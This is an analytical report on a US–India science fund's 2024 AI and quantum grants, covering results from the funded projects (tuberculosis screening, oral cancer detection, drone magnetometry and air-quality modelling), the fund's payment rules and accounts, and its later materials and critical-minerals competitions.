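Quantum applicants succeeded almost twice as often as AI applicants, but the numbers are too small to conclude that the fund favoured them. At the overall success rate, quantum applicants would have won about four grants instead of six.

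The grants were small for such a competitive call. The average NSF–DST award was almost four times as large, and the average NSF–MeitY award about seven times. The endowment fund's $120,000 also had to support both the American and the Indian partner. With a success rate of 8.7%, the expected value of an application was about $10,000, which is not much for the work of writing a joint proposal. Companies may have applied partly because an award from the two governments could help them attract customers and investors.

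### What the 17 projects are about

The medical AI projects deal with oral cancer, lung disease and seizures, among other conditions. Outside medicine, the fund chose projects on air quality, mosquito control and fish transport. The six quantum projects cover photon detectors, secure communication, chips, control software and gravity sensing. Some of these subjects are closely related. Quantum communication, for example, often encodes a message in single particles of light, so the receiver needs a detector that can register one photon at a time.

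None of the 17 projects studies the safety of AI systems. The closest one studies brain tumour images using explainable AI, a set of methods for finding out why a model gave a particular answer. Such a method might highlight the part of a scan that most influenced the model, so that a doctor can check whether it responded to the tumour or to something irrelevant. This could make a diagnostic tool safer, but the project covers only one medical application.

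The annual report lists "deliverables" for each project, but some of these are aims, so a listed device may not exist yet. Two issues of the forum's newsletter, *Shaping the Future of AI, Quantum and Space Collaborations* (2025) and *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2026), provide better evidence for four projects. These aren't independent assessments either, because the forum runs the fund and the articles appear under the project leaders' names.

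### Lung screening in Nuh

Qure.ai, a company in Mumbai, runs the lung project with the University of Michigan in Nuh, a district of Haryana with a high rate of tuberculosis. A health worker takes a chest X-ray with a portable machine, and Qure.ai's software, qXR, checks it for more than 30 signs of disease. The software can work offline. A radiologist reviews every case it flags, and the team follows patients through testing and treatment with a second program, qTrack. Qure.ai had qXR before the grant, so the project mainly tests whether the software is useful in a poor rural district.

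The team held ten screening camps and examined about 500 people at high risk of lung disease. The software flagged 82 of them as possible tuberculosis cases. According to IUSSTF, 51 people then had a tuberculosis test, 11 had the disease, and all 11 were connected with care. That is about one confirmed case for every 45 people screened. The rate would be lower in the general population, because the team chose people at high risk.

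At least 31 of the 82 people flagged had not been tested, so the true number of cases may be higher than 11. This suggests that getting people tested after the X-ray is a bigger obstacle than reading the X-ray. qTrack is meant to help with this problem, and IUSSTF reported that it reduced the share of patients lost to follow-up by 22%. However, IUSSTF did not give the original rate or describe the comparison group, so it is hard to know how much the program helped.

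In early checks, qXR agreed with the radiologists 78% of the time. Its accuracy could be higher or lower than that, because radiologists also make mistakes. IUSSTF did not say how many of the disagreements were false alarms, which lead to unnecessary tests, and how many were missed cases, which can leave infectious people untreated.

The software also flagged lung nodules in 100 people, most of them low-risk. The team recommended CT scans for some of the others, but IUSSTF did not report whether anyone had cancer.

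Some residents were reluctant to take part in the fieldwork because of the stigma attached to lung disease, though participation improved after the team worked with village leaders and religious organisations. Power cuts interrupted the digital systems. The portable X-ray machine broke down after continuous outdoor use, and the team moved the screening to health facilities, where a larger share of people tested positive.

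That last result does not necessarily mean that facilities are the better place to screen. People who visit a clinic are more likely to be ill already, and many might have been diagnosed anyway. The camps were meant to reach people who would not have gone to a clinic. A fair comparison would count the cases each approach found that the health system would otherwise have missed.

The team plans to screen 3,000 people and had screened about 500 of them by January 2026, fifteen months after the award ceremony. It had not yet published a paper on the results.

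### Oral cancer

The oral cancer project is more ambitious, and its results are harder to judge. Innovative Cancer Care and Rehabilitation, a company near Delhi, works on it with Photodynamic Solutions of Boston. Most oral cancers develop from visible patches in the mouth that can be treated early, but many Indian patients see a specialist only when the disease is advanced.

The partners want a dental clinic or village health centre to be able to find and treat these patches in one place. A small camera photographs the mouth in white light and records the faint glow that tissue gives off under certain wavelengths. Software then sorts the patches by risk. Clinicians can treat the high-risk ones with photodynamic therapy, in which light activates a drug that kills abnormal cells. The project also includes a digital programme to help patients stop using tobacco, the main cause of the disease.

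IUSSTF reported "excellent clinical outcomes" in early lesions, including complete responses to treatment. It did not say how many patients there were, how long doctors followed them or how accurate the software was. Accuracy matters because the partners hope to do without biopsies, in which case no laboratory test would catch a cancer that the software wrongly classed as harmless.

The most tangible result is a new department of photomedicine at a Max hospital in Vaishali, near Delhi, which IUSSTF described as the first in India. The department treats patients and trains staff. The partners have also developed battery-powered treatment equipment for rural clinics. Several other outcomes in the article closely resemble the objectives listed a page earlier, so some may still be plans.

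IUSSTF wrote that in the two medical projects, the Americans contribute expertise in AI and imaging, while the Indians understand local conditions and can bring the technology to many people. This description fits the oral cancer project fairly well, since a University of Arizona laboratory developed the camera. The lung project is closer to the reverse, since the AI comes from Mumbai and the Michigan radiologist Vikas Gulani helps check it against human readings and adjust its settings.

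### A drone that looks underground

India also supplies the machine learning in the gravity-sensing project, a partnership between Ashoka University near Delhi and Dirac Labs, a company in Madison. Buried ore and other structures slightly alter the gravity and magnetic field above them, so a sensitive enough instrument on a drone could help map what is underground without drilling. Quantum sensors can measure these differences by their effect on atoms.

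The main difficulty is that a drone's shaking and turning can swamp the tiny signals the sensor is meant to detect. Dirac Labs is working on calibration methods to correct for this. The Ashoka team, led by Debayan Gupta, is developing algorithms to remove the remaining noise and turn the readings into a map. The partners also hope such maps could one day help vehicles navigate where GPS does not work, such as underwater or in mines.

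Despite the project's name, Dirac Labs planned only to begin designing a gravity sensor with the grant, not to build one, according to IUSSTF. The practical work is on a magnetometer, which measures magnetic fields. The company already had a prototype and had tested it over a lake, where it detected small magnetic anomalies. IUSSTF published this account only three months after the award ceremony, so the grant probably contributed little or nothing to the lake test.

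### Air quality by the street

Official monitoring stations can show how polluted a city is, but the air on a busy road may be much worse than in a nearby park. Personal Air Quality Systems, a company in Bengaluru, wants to predict these local differences. It is working with the University of Maryland, Baltimore County to combine readings from its own sensors with satellite, weather and traffic data in a model that could estimate pollution in places without a sensor. The company plans to sell the forecasts to businesses and city planners and give research institutions and charities free access.

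In January 2025 the company had sensors in 23 cities, held several patents and was working on preliminary models. The sensor network was largely in place before the project could have had much effect, though IUSSTF presented it as an outcome. The useful test will be how well the model predicts readings from sensors whose data was not used to train it, and IUSSTF gave no figures for this.

The company hoped to raise $4 million, more than 30 times the size of the grant, to finish its models and expand. The fund's money can help a company show that an idea is worth pursuing, but bringing a product to market usually requires much larger private investment.

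Public results for the other 13 projects are hard to find.

### How the money is paid, and what the accounts show

The fund (USISTEF) pays its grants in instalments. Its *Terms and Conditions of the Grant* sets out the payment rules for the 2025 competition, and the rules for the AI and quantum grants were probably similar. The partners must sign an agreement on intellectual property before they receive any money, and each new instalment depends on satisfactory progress and audited accounts. The fund generally keeps back 10% until the project is complete, and the partners must return anything they haven't spent.

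The fund can also end a project that seems unlikely to succeed, and it suspends a grant if the company's founders leave, unless it agrees otherwise. It may therefore end up paying less than the $2 million awarded in 2024.

The grants that the fund charged as spending in its annual accounts fell from INR 86.4 million in 2022–23 to 66.9 million in 2023–24 and 36.2 million (about $430,000) in 2024–25, though this may not mean the fund was giving out less. Its income rose from INR 91.7 million in 2022–23 to 151.0 million in 2024–25, so the grants charged fell from 94% of income to 24%.

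However, the grants figure excludes advances, which are payments that grantees have not yet accounted for. If a company receives INR 4 million in February and has not reported how it used the money by the end of the financial year in March, the payment does not yet appear under grants. The AI and quantum winners were announced less than six months before the end of the 2024–25 financial year, so much of their early funding could be missing from that year's total.

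The decline may therefore reflect the gap between two rounds of grants more than a loss of interest in funding research. The accounts for 2025–26 should help show whether it does, because they ought to include spending on the 17 projects. The IUSSTF does not seem to have published those accounts by early December 2026.

The fund could easily afford the competition. At 2024 exchange rates, the 17 grants were worth about INR 170 million, slightly more than the fund's income for 2024–25, and the cost is spread over several years.

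### Advanced materials and critical minerals

At the October 2024 ceremony, the two governments also announced more than $1 million for a new competition on advanced materials and critical minerals. That was about half the sum for AI and quantum technology, and enough for eight or nine grants the size of the AI and quantum ones. The call for proposals followed in January 2025, and the fund held the award ceremony in New Delhi on 15 May 2026.

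A full list of winners is hard to find, but one is a team from Purdue University and IIT Bombay that is developing magnesium plates for broken bones. Unlike ordinary metal plates, these slowly dissolve as the bone heals. They are difficult to design because a plate has to stay strong while it bears weight, and different parts may need to dissolve at different speeds.

Purdue University's *Purdue–IIT Bombay Team Wins Indo-U.S. Award* describes how the team plans to control this. A machine at IIT Bombay builds up a plate in layers and can hammer or heat the metal as it goes, which changes how the plate corrodes. The Purdue group will develop "physics-informed" neural networks, which use known physical laws as well as data, to predict the effect of each treatment. The researchers aim to test a prototype in a simulated biological environment within the project's 24 months, so use in patients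 is still some way off.

This project shows that AI research continued after the fund changed its theme. It also grew out of an existing relationship between the two groups, whose leaders first visited each other's laboratories in 2016 and 2017, long before iCET.

The team sought nearly INR 10 million, which Purdue converted to $105,000. The same rupee amount would have been worth about $120,000 in 2024. The fund sets its budgets in rupees and does not compensate grantees for exchange-rate changes, so the American partners, whose costs are mostly in dollars, have less to spend when the rupee falls.

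### The 2026 competition

The fund's latest competition covers critical minerals and quantum technology, and AI is no longer a separate theme. The maximum grant is INR 15 million (about $165,000 by DST's conversion) for up to 24 months. This is about 50% more than the 2024 grants when measured in rupees, but 38% more in dollars.

The fund presented its AI and quantum grants under iCET and now presents this competition under TRUST and Pax Silica, an American-led framework for secure technology supply chains. The choice of minerals closely follows government policy. News On AIR's *India, US sign key agreement to strengthen supply, mining and processing* (2026) reported on 26 May that the two countries had signed a framework on critical minerals and rare earths. DST advertised the competition five weeks later.

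The basic model is unchanged. IUSSTF's *Call for Proposals for Building U.S.–India Partnerships to Drive Innovation* requires each project to have an American and an Indian partner throughout, and at least one must be a business, preferably small or medium-sized. Products must be past the idea stage. DST's notice ran from 30 June to 31 July, so teams without a partner had little time to find one.

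The fund does not appear to have announced any winners yet. The AI and quantum competition took almost 16 months from the summit announcement to the ceremony, and the materials competition took about as long from the opening of the call. At that pace, the next awards would come in autumn 2027.
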